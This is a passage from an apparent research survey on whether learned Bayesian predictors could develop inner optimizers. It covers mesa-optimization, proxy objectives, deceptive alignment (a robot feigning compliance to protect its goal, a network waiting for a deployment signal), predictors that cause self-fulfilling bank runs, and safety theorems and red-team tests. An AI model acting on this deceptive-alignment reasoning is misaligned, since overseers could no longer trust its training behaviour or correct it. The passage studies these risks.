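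Hubinger and colleagues expected built-in optimization to lower the incentive to learn it, and their toy model can show when this would work. With ten kinds of case and the same budget and cost curve as before, tuning alone gives 10 bits per case and an internal search gives 40. If an outside search adds bits that an internal one couldn't have found, both totals rise equally and the internal search keeps its advantage. If the two searches find the same things, so that only the better one counts, tuning plus an outside search worth more than 30 bits beats the internal search. The outside search must therefore find what the internal one would, and it must already be running during training, since code added afterwards can't change what training rewarded. One of the 2019 paper's authors also pointed out on the forum that built-in search might stop an inner optimizer from arising but wouldn't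 make one any better aligned.

### Training on the improved answers

The outside search could also restore the incentive for internal search that it was meant to remove. According to the forum summary of Millidge's post, developers can use direct optimization to improve the data that an amortized system learns from. Once the Explainer has helped produce 0.69 for the bridge, developers may be tempted to train the Predictor to give 0.69 immediately. The Predictor would then have to reproduce in one pass what previously took a hundred. It could do this by searching internally or by learning more direct mappings, and experiments on networks trained on the results of search can show which happens.

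In the published design, Bengio and colleagues use the same symbol for direct and averaged answers, so requiring training to aim at the exact posterior doesn't by itself force the two to match. But their objective also penalizes explanations whose probabilities don't support the conclusion. If that penalty compared the direct 0.50 with the averaged 0.69, raising the direct answer would be one way to reduce it. Developers could avoid this pressure by exempting direct answers to hard questions and always using the Explainer for those questions, but each answer would then take many passes through the network.

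## The case that learned search would have objectives of its own

On the third view, a network that learned to search internally would probably rank its candidates by an objective that nobody chose, because training is based only on its answers. Once the network is in use, the candidates that rank highest on that objective may no longer be the most accurate.

Hubinger and colleagues divide the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained network's internal objective to match the training objective. The Predictor has an advantage in outer alignment, since the posterior predictive is the unique optimum of the log loss, but even a perfect loss would leave inner alignment unsolved. Some holders of this view regard stories about how a search might go wrong as only illustrations.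 They worry because no known result rules out a misaligned search, even in a network that only makes predictions.

### One training record, many scores

In a toy example from the 2019 paper, a system earns reward when a lamp lights, and pressing a button always lights the lamp ten seconds later. A search that maximizes light and a search that maximizes button presses both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light and not with the press, which is a clue to what is being rewarded, but training selects on behaviour, and the two searches behave identically.

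Some of this freedom is harmless in an inference network. Squaring the product of prior and likelihood leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so a search that keeps the best twenty would keep the same twenty. Training on probabilities with log loss also constrains the score more tightly than rewarding actions does, at least on the kinds of question that training covers. In the earlier example with two candidate settings, A and B, a network that only had to bet on whether the lamp would light would bet correctly with any weight on A above one half. To report the exact probability of 0.74, it needs a weight of 0.8.

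Training does not constrain how the score ranks explanations on questions that never come up. Suppose there are ten kinds of such questions, and on each the score can rank the true explanation either above or below a false one. Then 1,024 patterns of ranking fit the same training record, and only one is right on all ten. Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that most inner optimizers that do well in training would have the wrong objective.

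Counting the possible scores isn't enough to establish that. A similar count would predict that a network fitted to points on a straight line will memorize them, because there are many ways to memorize the points and produce different values between them. This count leaves out how many settings of the weights produce the same line. The result of training a learned search likewise depends on how easily training reaches each score, and training might be more likely to reach one simple score than the other 1,023 combined.

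Having a search criterion is also not the same as having a goal in the world, since a network that scores switch settings badly is only wrong about boxes. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with search directed at a coherent but unsafe objective. In a footnote, they say they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. The argument that a predictor's learned search would have objectives of its own depends heavily on this assumption.

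### Why training might favour proxies

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach the door of a maze when every door in training is red. Its internal objective could be to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, a system with the second objective would navigate competently to the wrong place.

Their other examples are cleaning robots. One maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps floors clean in training but later gives it a reason to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner, and eventually vacuums up the soil in a potted plant. A third aims to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans only because it mistakenly believes that dirt ceases to exist once it leaves the floor, so it would behave worse if it understood the world better.

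The paper gives several reasons why training might produce a proxy instead of the real objective. A proxy saves computation because the network doesn't have to work out things that were already settled during training, such as what tends to help. In the paper's analogy, evolution gave children a dislike of pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Some proxies are also simpler to describe than the real objective. Gradient descent builds a network piece by piece, so an objective that needs fewer working parts may develop first. Hubinger and colleagues suggest an inner optimizer might start out pursuing proxies and become aligned only later, if at all.

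The saving in computation is in tension with the second view. A tight limit on computation makes large internal searches unlikely, but it also favours easily computed proxies in any searches that remain. The paper therefore calls a penalty on computing time "a double-edged sword".

These arguments apply to some Bayesian prediction tasks more than others. For the box, multiplying the prior by the likelihood is already a short rule, so a proxy would be little simpler. A proxy could have a larger advantage in natural language. A search for explanations of a news report might score each one by how readily experts would accept it, which is easier to judge than its probability and would usually give a similar ranking. Where experts are wrong, the search would favor the wrong explanation they would most readily accept. How far a learned score would depart from the posterior is an empirical question,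 and the 2019 paper reports no measurements. The closest existing systems it mentions are reinforcement learners whose developers claimed that the trained network ran its own learning procedure, but those networks were trained on rewards rather than posterior prediction.

### Deceptive alignment

The most alarming case in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which an inner optimizer performs well in training only to protect its own objective. In the paper's example, a robot is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can change the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the last three.

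Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The inner optimizer must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

A network trained only on simulated boxes could learn about its own training only from those boxes. A Predictor that reads natural language could learn a lot more, because its data may describe how developers train and deploy AI systems. The paper makes a similar point about a system that forecasts technology stocks. The same data could lead the Predictor to expect that training will end. The condition about long-range objectives is the hardest to satisfy. Hubinger and colleagues think such objectives are most plausible when the training task requires planning across episodes, which a series of unrelated prediction problems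 doesn't.

If all three conditions did hold, further training might not correct the internal objective, because it would no longer affect the answers given in training and so would be under little pressure to change. According to the paper, the objective would probably become more or less fixed, apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster computation.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this argument for networks that learn to imitate people. An imitator predicts what a person would do next, so much of their reasoning also applies to other predictors. They first argue that an optimizer inside such a network does not need to represent a world that continues after the network has answered. It could do its job with only a model of the computation it takes part in, and a belief that its answers affect the Earth would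 add complexity without improving any predictions.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that gradient descent would gradually remove the weights behind deception or turn them to something useful. A deceptive imitator must contain a part that works out what a person would do, because it has to give that answer in training. The deceptive part only controls whether that answer is output, and in training a constant "yes" would do equally well. They grant that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the architecture and becomes more complicated when the two parts share weights. Still, it points to a gap in the 2019 account, which requires the deceptive part to survive a long period in which it contributes nothing to accuracy. Neither side tested its claim on a trained predictor.

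### The predictor as a consequentialist

Some writers on AI safety forums argue more directly that the best predictor would be a consequentialist, a system that chooses whatever it expects to advance its objective most, even if that means manipulating people or taking over its own hardware. They argue that training on varied data favors general abilities, and that goal-directed reasoning is one of these. Such a predictor would already be choosing which computations to run to improve its accuracy, which some regard as a form of agency. Once it could affect the world, it would naturally use that ability to improve its accuracy too. One proponent concedes that this isn't logically necessary and presents it as a default assumption.

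Critics reply that developers build a predictor by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, not by confining an agent and ordering it to predict. To illustrate the difference, suppose a bank has a 0.3 chance of failing, but if the network announced a probability of 0.95, frightened customers would withdraw their money and the true chance would rise to 0.95.

| Answer | Average log loss on past records | Average log loss if people act on the answer |
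|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 2.11 | 0.20 |

A network that aimed for accuracy in use would have reason to cause the bank run. Fitting it to past records penalizes the same answer heavily. In symbols, let F(w, v) be the average loss of a network with weights w on events that follow the answers of a network with weights v. A process that rewarded useful influence would use the full derivative of F(w, w), which is

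∂F/∂w + ∂F/∂v, evaluated at v = w.

Training on fixed data uses only the first term. The second, which measures how the answers change the world, never reaches the weights.

Proponents answer that fixed data may not be enough. A consequentialist that could not influence anything during training would give the same answers as a harmless predictor. Once it understood its situation, it would behave well until deployment. Critics point out that the same is true of a network that predicts well in training and displays a picture of a paperclip afterwards, so equal performance in training is no reason to expect one of these networks over any other.

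The critics also question how gradient descent would produce a consequentialist that could always tell training from deployment. It would first have to pass through consequentialists that sometimes guessed wrong. These would give distorted answers during training, and the resulting errors would push the weights away from such planning. This objection is strong if the consequentialist develops gradually through visible mistakes, but weaker if general reasoning develops first for honest prediction and acquires new uses only later. The participants argued from intuitions about what training tends to find, without experiments, and did not reach agreement.

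### Optimal planning as a simple hypothesis

David Krueger raised a related worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something like a planning process when it imitates them. But it is unlikely to learn exactly the right one. People plan over a limited period and want limited amounts of things, and the model might infer a planner without those limits. Krueger noted that the key feature is data produced by long-range planning, which would include much of what a Predictor reads. He was unsure how serious the problem was, and said the errors might be harmless.

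Cohen and Hutter restate the argument as saying that "accomplish X (optimally)" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator that learned the simpler concept would pursue X by any means, including taking control of humanity. They answer that the data count against the simpler concept, because no one has ever behaved optimally in that sense and even very thorough human effort looks nothing like it.

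Evidence can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose the optimal planner takes 50 fewer bits to describe than the human model, which makes it about 10¹⁵ times more probable at the start. If the human model gives each observed decision a probability of 0.5 and the optimal planner gives it 0.05, each decision shifts the odds tenfold toward the human model, which becomes the more probable of the two after sixteen decisions.

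Some decisions may fit both models, for example in narrow tasks where people do choose the best option. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data together. They say a model in which people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few would be "curiously cumbersome". They also don't accept that a predictor might slip from one model to the other because the two are similar. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change that gives a better explanation.

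In an earlier forum exchange, Krueger called a version of this reply "a very good argument" but doubted that neural networks learn like Bayesian predictors. He pictured learning as a series of sudden insights mixed with memorization. A network might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. If so, the worry applies to networks still in training, and to rare contexts where the network has seen too little data to learn those limits. The calculation above assumes exact updating, so it can't rule out either case.

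### Bayesian guarantees and local search

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) analyses an imitator that follows Bayes' rule. The imitator keeps many models of a human demonstrator and tracks their posterior probabilities. It acts only when the leading models agree, and otherwise leaves the decision to the human. If the true model is among the leading models, a malign model can cause harm only through an action that the true model also predicts. This bounds how far the imitator can stray from the demonstrator.

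One of the authors of the 2019 paper objected that real training doesn't work like this. Exact Bayesian methods take so much computation that developers will always prefer something more efficient, such as gradient descent. Gradient descent is a local search, which improves one network step by step. At best it resembles picking the single most probable model, and it comes without comparable error bounds. Training several networks from different starting points might not restore them, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. (Even an exact Bayesian would face a separate worry, about hypotheses that themselves contain agents.)

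The objection applies directly to amortized inference, where gradient descent produces the network, and the network can make large errors on rare queries even when its average loss is low.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a remedy very similar to a prior-fitted network. Developers would train a predictor on artificial worlds drawn from a broad prior and let it decline to answer when unsure. If the real world were like another draw from that prior, deployment would be indistinguishable from training, so the network could not misbehave only in deployment. Testing it in n such worlds, each lasting as long as its deployment, would reduce the chance of failure to roughly 1/n.

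The objector replied that a competitive system would need real text, which could reveal the date and whether training was still under way. A network could also wait for a signal that no tester can produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. Both eventually agreed that the difficulty was the assumption that the real world resembles a draw from the training prior. A programmer can make that assumption true for the box, but it is much harder to defend for a Predictor that learns from human writing and then answers questions about events its training data could not include.

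## The case that a disinterested predictor's search would stay harmless

People who hold the fourth view accept that a trained Predictor may search internally and will make errors, but they argue that nothing in training would arrange those errors into a harmful pattern. Bengio and colleagues trace the risk of misaligned AI to implicit agency, goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They blame two common practices: training on human writing, which can teach a system to imitate human drives, and then rewarding its answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

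Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor disinterested because it should have no stake in the outcomes its answers bring about. It could forecast what a swindler will say next, or how people will react to the forecast, without choosing the forecast for its effects. Older proposals for safe question-answering AI were meant to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system in containment, so that it probably never develops preferences.

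### Training without consequences

In consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its released answers. The rule covers the loss, the weight updates and the choice of which saved version to deploy. If a developer tried ten saved versions on customers and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, that would break the rule, because a version could win by making its forecasts come true.

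The Predictor may still learn to predict consequences. Its designers treat each released answer as an intervention, an event set from outside whose effects the Predictor can be asked about. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.30 and 0.95 are both consistent with their own effects, and nothing in training favours either. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the Predictor, has to choose between them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as lower predicted harm. The bank's actual outcome may enter the dataset for a later training run, but not the current one.

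Bengio and colleagues also want to keep deployment outcomes from influencing which future Predictors are selected. This may be hard to maintain over several generations, since a company that drops a design after complaints is selecting based on deployment outcomes.

The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. Take any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike, so that matching updates are equally likely. In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the Predictor's announced chance of a step to the right influences the real chance. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. Let b(z) be the amount by which the announced chance exceeds one half when the marker is at z. A Predictor that is itself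 invariant must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z).

To steer the marker to 10 from everywhere, b would have to be positive at both 5 and −5, which the equation rules out. Steering to 0 is still possible because 0 is its own mirror image.

A real Predictor will make lopsided errors, so the symmetry condition applies only to the training process. If the starting weights are symmetric too, training is as likely to produce a network that steers to 10 as one that steers to −10, though a single run could still produce either. With K interchangeable targets, the chance that the network steers to a particular one is at most 1/K. How much this helps against a real harm depends on how many equally probable counterparts the harm has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also leave open exactly how the symmetry condition relates to the plain rule against using consequences.

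### Which Predictors count as dangerous

The training loss J is zero if every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise. For the coin after heads, heads, tails, the average log loss minus 0.673 would behave this way, since 0.673 is the exact answer's average log loss. Because the dataset stays fixed, the usual question of whether a network will generalize becomes how closely it approaches the posterior. The safety theorem doesn't establish whether the posterior itself reflects the relevant hazards.

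Danger is relative to a harmful event H that the developers specify. Write logit(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The residual risk of a Predictor Q is

a(Q) = logit P(H if Q answers behind the guardrail) − logit P(H if the system never answers),

or zero if that is negative. P is the exact posterior. If answering raised the chance of H from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the residual risk would be about 2.3. A Predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds a threshold that the developers choose, called A_safe. The definition refers only to effects, so a Predictor with no goal at all can be dangerous.

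The guardrail checks one answer at a time, while A_safe limits the whole deployment. If 10,000 answers each raised the log-odds of H by 0.001 and these increases added up, the total would be 10. That would multiply the odds of H by about 22,000, although no single answer looked risky. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that a guardrail run by the exact posterior would keep the total below A_safe.

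The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It does not cover disasters that one ordinary mistake could cause, or deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

### The theorem step by step

The theorem limits the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. It groups Predictors into loss bands, each a narrow range of J, so Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a band.

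Let ν(B) be the chance that the network is in band B after some number of training steps. The chance that it is dangerous is the sum, over all bands, of

(share of dangerous Predictors in B after training) × ν(B).

By the definition of C_bad, the share after training is at most C_bad times the share at the start. By the definition of R_shell, the share at the start is at most R_shell. Every term is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell × ν(B), and the ν(B) add up to one, so

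chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In an invented example that illustrates the two factors, a Predictor answers twenty yes-or-no questions, and its loss is the number of wrong answers. Random starting weights make every pattern of right and wrong answers equally likely. Four of the questions are about whether something is harmful, and the Predictor is dangerous only if it gets all four wrong.

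| Wrong answers | Predictors in band | Dangerous Predictors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,140 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 16 | 0.10% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 8,008 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Suppose training ends with four wrong answers 70 percent of the time and five the rest of the time, and makes the dangerous share at most ten times larger. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is then at most 0.5 percent. The theorem's simpler product uses only the band with the larger dangerous share and gives a bound of 1 percent.

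The last row shows a weakness of the simple product. If R_shell covers every band, the single Predictor that gets everything wrong makes R_shell equal 1, and the bound becomes useless. An appendix in the paper avoids this by weighting each band by the chance that training is in that band.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is algebra once one grants the requirement on C_bad, which is only that C_bad be finite. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1. They say neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the case for safety depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

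For R_shell, the reason is that a band contains a vast number of possible error patterns, and very few of them sustain a particular harmful plan. For C_bad, the reason is that training receives no signal about harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only if something that does affect training, such as the slope or curvature of the loss, happened to correlate with how dangerous a Predictor is.

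Readers who doubt the requirement on C_bad can rely instead on a simpler result in another appendix. The Predictor approaches the posterior given enough computation, so if the posterior's own guardrail is adequate, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. But any network deployed in practice will have had only finite training, and this result doesn't show that such a network is safe.

### What the paper says about inner optimizers

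Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that an inner optimizer could arise and generalize in goal-directed ways that the loss never rewarded. They reply that sustaining H takes a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, whether the errors come from an inner optimizer, ordinary approximation error or a belief that some hidden schemer produced the data. The theorem counts Predictors with such patterns, whatever their cause.

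If the posterior gave significant weight to explanations involving a hidden schemer, it would also predict the schemer's harms, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. A malicious process inside the network's weights would be part of the approximation rather than the posterior, so this argument doesn't cover it. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a process couldn't act through the Explainer's stated arguments, since people can read those and training penalizes inconsistent ones.

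They concede that a network could still hold information in a form that its explanations never express. Getting a model to report such information is an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Their remaining worry is that an inner optimizer in the weights could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would have to either reveal its agency in the explanations or keep up a coordinated pattern of errors, which they describe as high-loss behaviour.

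As with other rare queries, though, such errors might barely raise the average loss. If the optimizer distorted one training question in 100,000 and each distortion added 5 to that question's log loss, the average would rise by 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum weight on safety questions as a group, but any single question could still have very little weight.

### Ten thousand errors or one shared flaw

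The paper illustrates how rare dangerous Predictors might be with a mental health chatbot that uses the Predictor as its guardrail. H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Causing it takes 100 critical turns of conversation with each user, so the guardrail must wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1 in 100 Predictors in a loss band makes the dangerous error on any given turn, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the 1 in 100 illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

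This test of the example is not in the paper, and its figures are invented. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that produces all 10,000 errors. Then at least one in a million makes all of them, however small that share would be if the errors were independent. The error rate on any single turn would still be about 1 in 100. If the rate is 1 in 100 on every turn, the share of Predictors that make every error can be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. If the full set of errors instead required ten independent causes, each present in 1 Predictor in 100, the share would be 10⁻²⁰. The share therefore depends far more on the number of separate causes than on the number of errors.

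In the compression argument, search is attractive largely because the network can reuse it across queries. The network would also reuse the search's internal score, so a mistake in that score could distort thousands of answers in the same way. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which blocks plans that depend on stored information, but a fixed bias in the weights could still affect answers across queries.

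The best reply is that the flaw would also have to lower the harm estimates that matter. A score that undervalued complicated explanations would lower some harm estimates and raise others, and the raised ones would trigger the guardrail. If only one in a thousand such flaws lowered the estimate on every critical turn, the share would fall from one in a million to one in a billion.

How demanding this condition is depends on the rest of the system. In the chatbot example, the chatbot writes the harmful replies, so the Predictor only has to underestimate their harm, perhaps because its search is biased toward innocent explanations of a conversation. Such a bias can arise without a goal, though training would tend to correct it because it raises the loss on many harm questions. Without a chatbot, the Predictor's ordinary answers would have to cause the harm while its harm estimates were too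 low to reveal it. Errors coordinated in this way seem much more likely to come from a goal, and they should be much rarer.

The same reasoning affects C_bad. Suppose that at the start one Predictor in a million in some band searches, one searcher in a thousand is dangerous, and no other Predictor in the band is. The dangerous share is then one in a billion. If training usually reaches this band by learning to search, so that half the trained networks there are searchers, the dangerous share rises to 1 in 2,000. C_bad is then at least 500,000, although training received no signal about harm. Training favoured search for its accuracy, and this raised the dangerous share because all the dangerous Predictors search. On these figures, safety depends mainly on how often a learned search points toward the harm, and the huge number of possible error patterns gives little protection.

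### Flat directions in the loss

A geometric argument in the paper's appendix supports the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. It treats the errors of a Predictor in some band as a point on a sphere. In an invented example, the sphere has a million dimensions, 10,000 of which concern the harm. If every direction is equally likely, about 1 percent of the total squared error will fall on the harm questions. If danger requires 2 percent, the appendix's bound implies that at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ of Predictors are dangerous.

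Bengio and colleagues caution that the directions may not be equally likely. A flat direction is a way of changing the Predictor that hardly alters its loss. Suppose the loss is 100a² + b², where a is an error about everyday matters and b is an error about harm. At a loss of 1, a can be at most 0.1, while b can be as large as 1, so a typical Predictor in the band has much larger errors about harm than about everyday matters. If harm errors lie along flat directions, their usual share of the squared error could already be 2 percent, and the reason for expecting danger to be rare would no longer hold.

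Questions about harm that rarely appear in training would create flat directions of this kind. The required minimum weight on safety questions should help, provided it covers the particular questions on which the harm depends.

### Trying to falsify the claim

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test whether dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many networks from independent starting weights, record their losses and focus on the narrow bands of loss where training tends to end. Red teams, who try to provoke failures, would then search those bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a search that found none would not confirm it, because the red teams may have missed some.

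Sampling low-loss bands directly is impractical because random starting weights almost never give an accurate network. The paper suggests stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the training steps so that the network moves among weights with similar losses. To check C_bad, it suggests that researchers could test whether, among networks in one band, the slope or curvature of the loss predicts which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set. If it predicts this well, that would be a sign that training could favour that set.

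Sampling can detect only fairly common dangers. If testers who would recognize a dangerous network find none among 300 independently trained ones, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a network trained this way being dangerous is below about 1 percent. To show in the same way that the chance is below one in a million, they would need about three million networks.

Shared flaws that are less than catastrophic may be easier to find. If each of the 10,000 chatbot errors had an independent 1 in 100 chance of occurring, nearly every network would make between 70 and 130 of them. Networks that made several hundred would be evidence of common causes, even if none made all 10,000. The paper doesn't propose this comparison, but making it wouldn't require a dangerous network.

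### Limiting the errors directly

Another approach, used by the Bayesian imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, is to limit what any flawed model can do without estimating how many flawed models there are. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the exact rule. The imitator ranks its models of a human demonstrator by posterior probability. A model belongs to the leading group if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the group assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator.

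Suppose three leading models give "approve" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and give the remaining probability to "refuse". The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, which is 0.6 for "approve" and 0.1 for "refuse", and asks for help with probability 0.3. If the true model is in the group, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Malign models in the group can then only make it ask more often, even if every model but the true one shares the same flaw.

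If the true model has prior probability w, it stays in the group throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. When w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this bound is 99.9 percent. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the requests for help become rarer over time, and that an event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator.

The general bounds are very loose. In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients and had 531,441 models to consider. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but in the simulation that sum averaged less than 500. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better general bound is possible.

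Commenters on the forum post worried about how many requests for help the imitator would need. If the honest model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, treacherous models could start out 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable, and ruling them out might take an impossible number of requests. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute the honest answer before deciding when to depart from it. A commenter replied that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so the part that computes the honest answer needn't be simpler than the whole treacherous model.

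The guarantee also depends on the true model being among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen accepted that separately trained networks may share their errors, and claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning, where at least one candidate, the true model, is free of those errors.

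## Whether a fixed number of layers can handle intractable queries

One argument against learned search is that a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation per query. Theorems about how hard probabilistic queries can be and about what a fixed number of layers can compute both affect the case for learned search.

### A logic puzzle inside a belief network

A belief network, or Bayesian network, describes a set of uncertain facts. It lists which facts directly influence each fact and gives a probability for every combination of those influences. The probability of a complete description is the product of the matching entries,

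P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | influences on x₁) × … × P(xₙ | influences on xₙ).

Inference in a belief network means computing the probability of one fact given others. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof works because belief networks can encode logic puzzles. A fast method that worked on every belief network could therefore be used to quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

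Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may come to a dinner, and the host sets four conditions. Ana or Ben must come. If Ana comes, Carla must come too. Ben and Carla can't both come. Ben can come only if Ana does. In the belief network, a separate fair coin decides whether each guest comes, and each condition is a variable that is true exactly when the guest list satisfies it. Of the eight equally likely lists, only the one with just Ana and Carla satisfies all four conditions, so a random list satisfies them all with probability 1/8.

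The network also needs an override, which is true only if six extra coins all land heads. Its prior probability is therefore 1/64. The dinner takes place if the guest list works or the override is true. Given that the dinner took place, the posterior probability of the override is

(1/64) / (1/64 + 63/64 × 1/8) = 0.11.

If the host also forbids Ana and Carla from coming together, no list works. The override is then the only possible explanation, so its posterior rises to 1. Computing that posterior therefore reveals whether the puzzle has a solution.

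The same construction shows why approximation is hard. With sixty guests and 120 override coins, the posterior is 1 if no list works and below 10⁻¹⁷ if even one does. An answer within 0.4 of the true posterior would distinguish the two cases, so a fast method that guaranteed this accuracy would solve the puzzle. Dagum and Luby proved the general result, for both absolute and relative error, in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993). Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem. According to Huggins, a fast randomized method that was accurate with high probability would contradict what complexity theorists believe.

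### Worst cases and ordinary cases

These worst-case results show that no fast method is likely to handle every belief network, but many networks are easy. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, linked the hardness of approximation to conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Huggins describes their fast randomized method for networks without such extremes. The method requires that changing the influences on a fact never changes the fact's probability by too large a factor.

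The dinner network does not meet this requirement, because its conditions are true or false with certainty. If the host instead misjudged one list in ten, some dinners would take place by mistake. With sixty guests and only one workable list, mistakes would account for nearly all dinners. The posterior probability of the override would then be close to zero whether or not the puzzle had a solution, so the query would be easy to answer.

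Huggins concludes that near-certainty causes the difficulty, and that queries about the same network can differ in how hard they are. This suggests that the Predictor's intractable queries are more often about mathematics, software and formal rules than about weather or elections. For example, whether a program can ever reach a dangerous state can depend on a puzzle like the host's.

Even among logic puzzles, the worst case may be rare. Random puzzles with few conditions almost always have a solution, and those with very many almost never do. A network could usually tell whether either kind has a solution by counting conditions, and would need a better method only for puzzles in between.

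### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Most language models and many prior-fitted networks are transformers. Each layer of a transformer processes all parts of the input at once, so the network can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of simple logic gates can solve these problems in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The circuit can include gates that output the majority value of their inputs, and the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with the input length. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC⁰. Tracking a long series of shuffles and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph are probably outside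 it, though the proofs rely on widely accepted conjectures.

This limit differs from NP-hardness. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and performs a long list of known shuffles. The belief network is a simple chain, and a step-by-step program finds the ball with one operation per shuffle. If the conjectures hold, no transformer of fixed depth can find the ball for lists of every length. A fixed-depth network can therefore fail on queries that are easy for a step-by-step program, whereas on the hardest belief networks a step-by-step program would fail too.

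Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth trained networks needed. They trained transformers on 100 million series of shuffles of five objects and recorded the greatest length at which each network was at least 95 percent accurate. With the width of the layers fixed at 512, the required number of layers followed

layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8.

Doubling the number of shuffles a network could track required about five more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven shuffles. On these fits, a 24-layer network of width 512 can track about 310 shuffles, while a six-layer network would need a width of about 700 trillion to match it. That width is an extrapolation far beyond those tested, but it shows that width is a poor substitute for depth on this task.

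Later theoretical work supports the same conclusion. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) showed that fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰, but nothing beyond it, when enough blank tokens are added to the input as working space. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that this limit depends on depth and numerical precision. Greater width and a different type of attention did not change it, provided each position could store enough information.

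### Loops and written steps

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions can grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal show how this solves the path problem. The network first marks every pair of points that has a direct link. In each round, it marks i as connected to j if i is already connected to some point k and k to j. The length of path it can detect doubles each round, so ten rounds are enough for about a thousand points.

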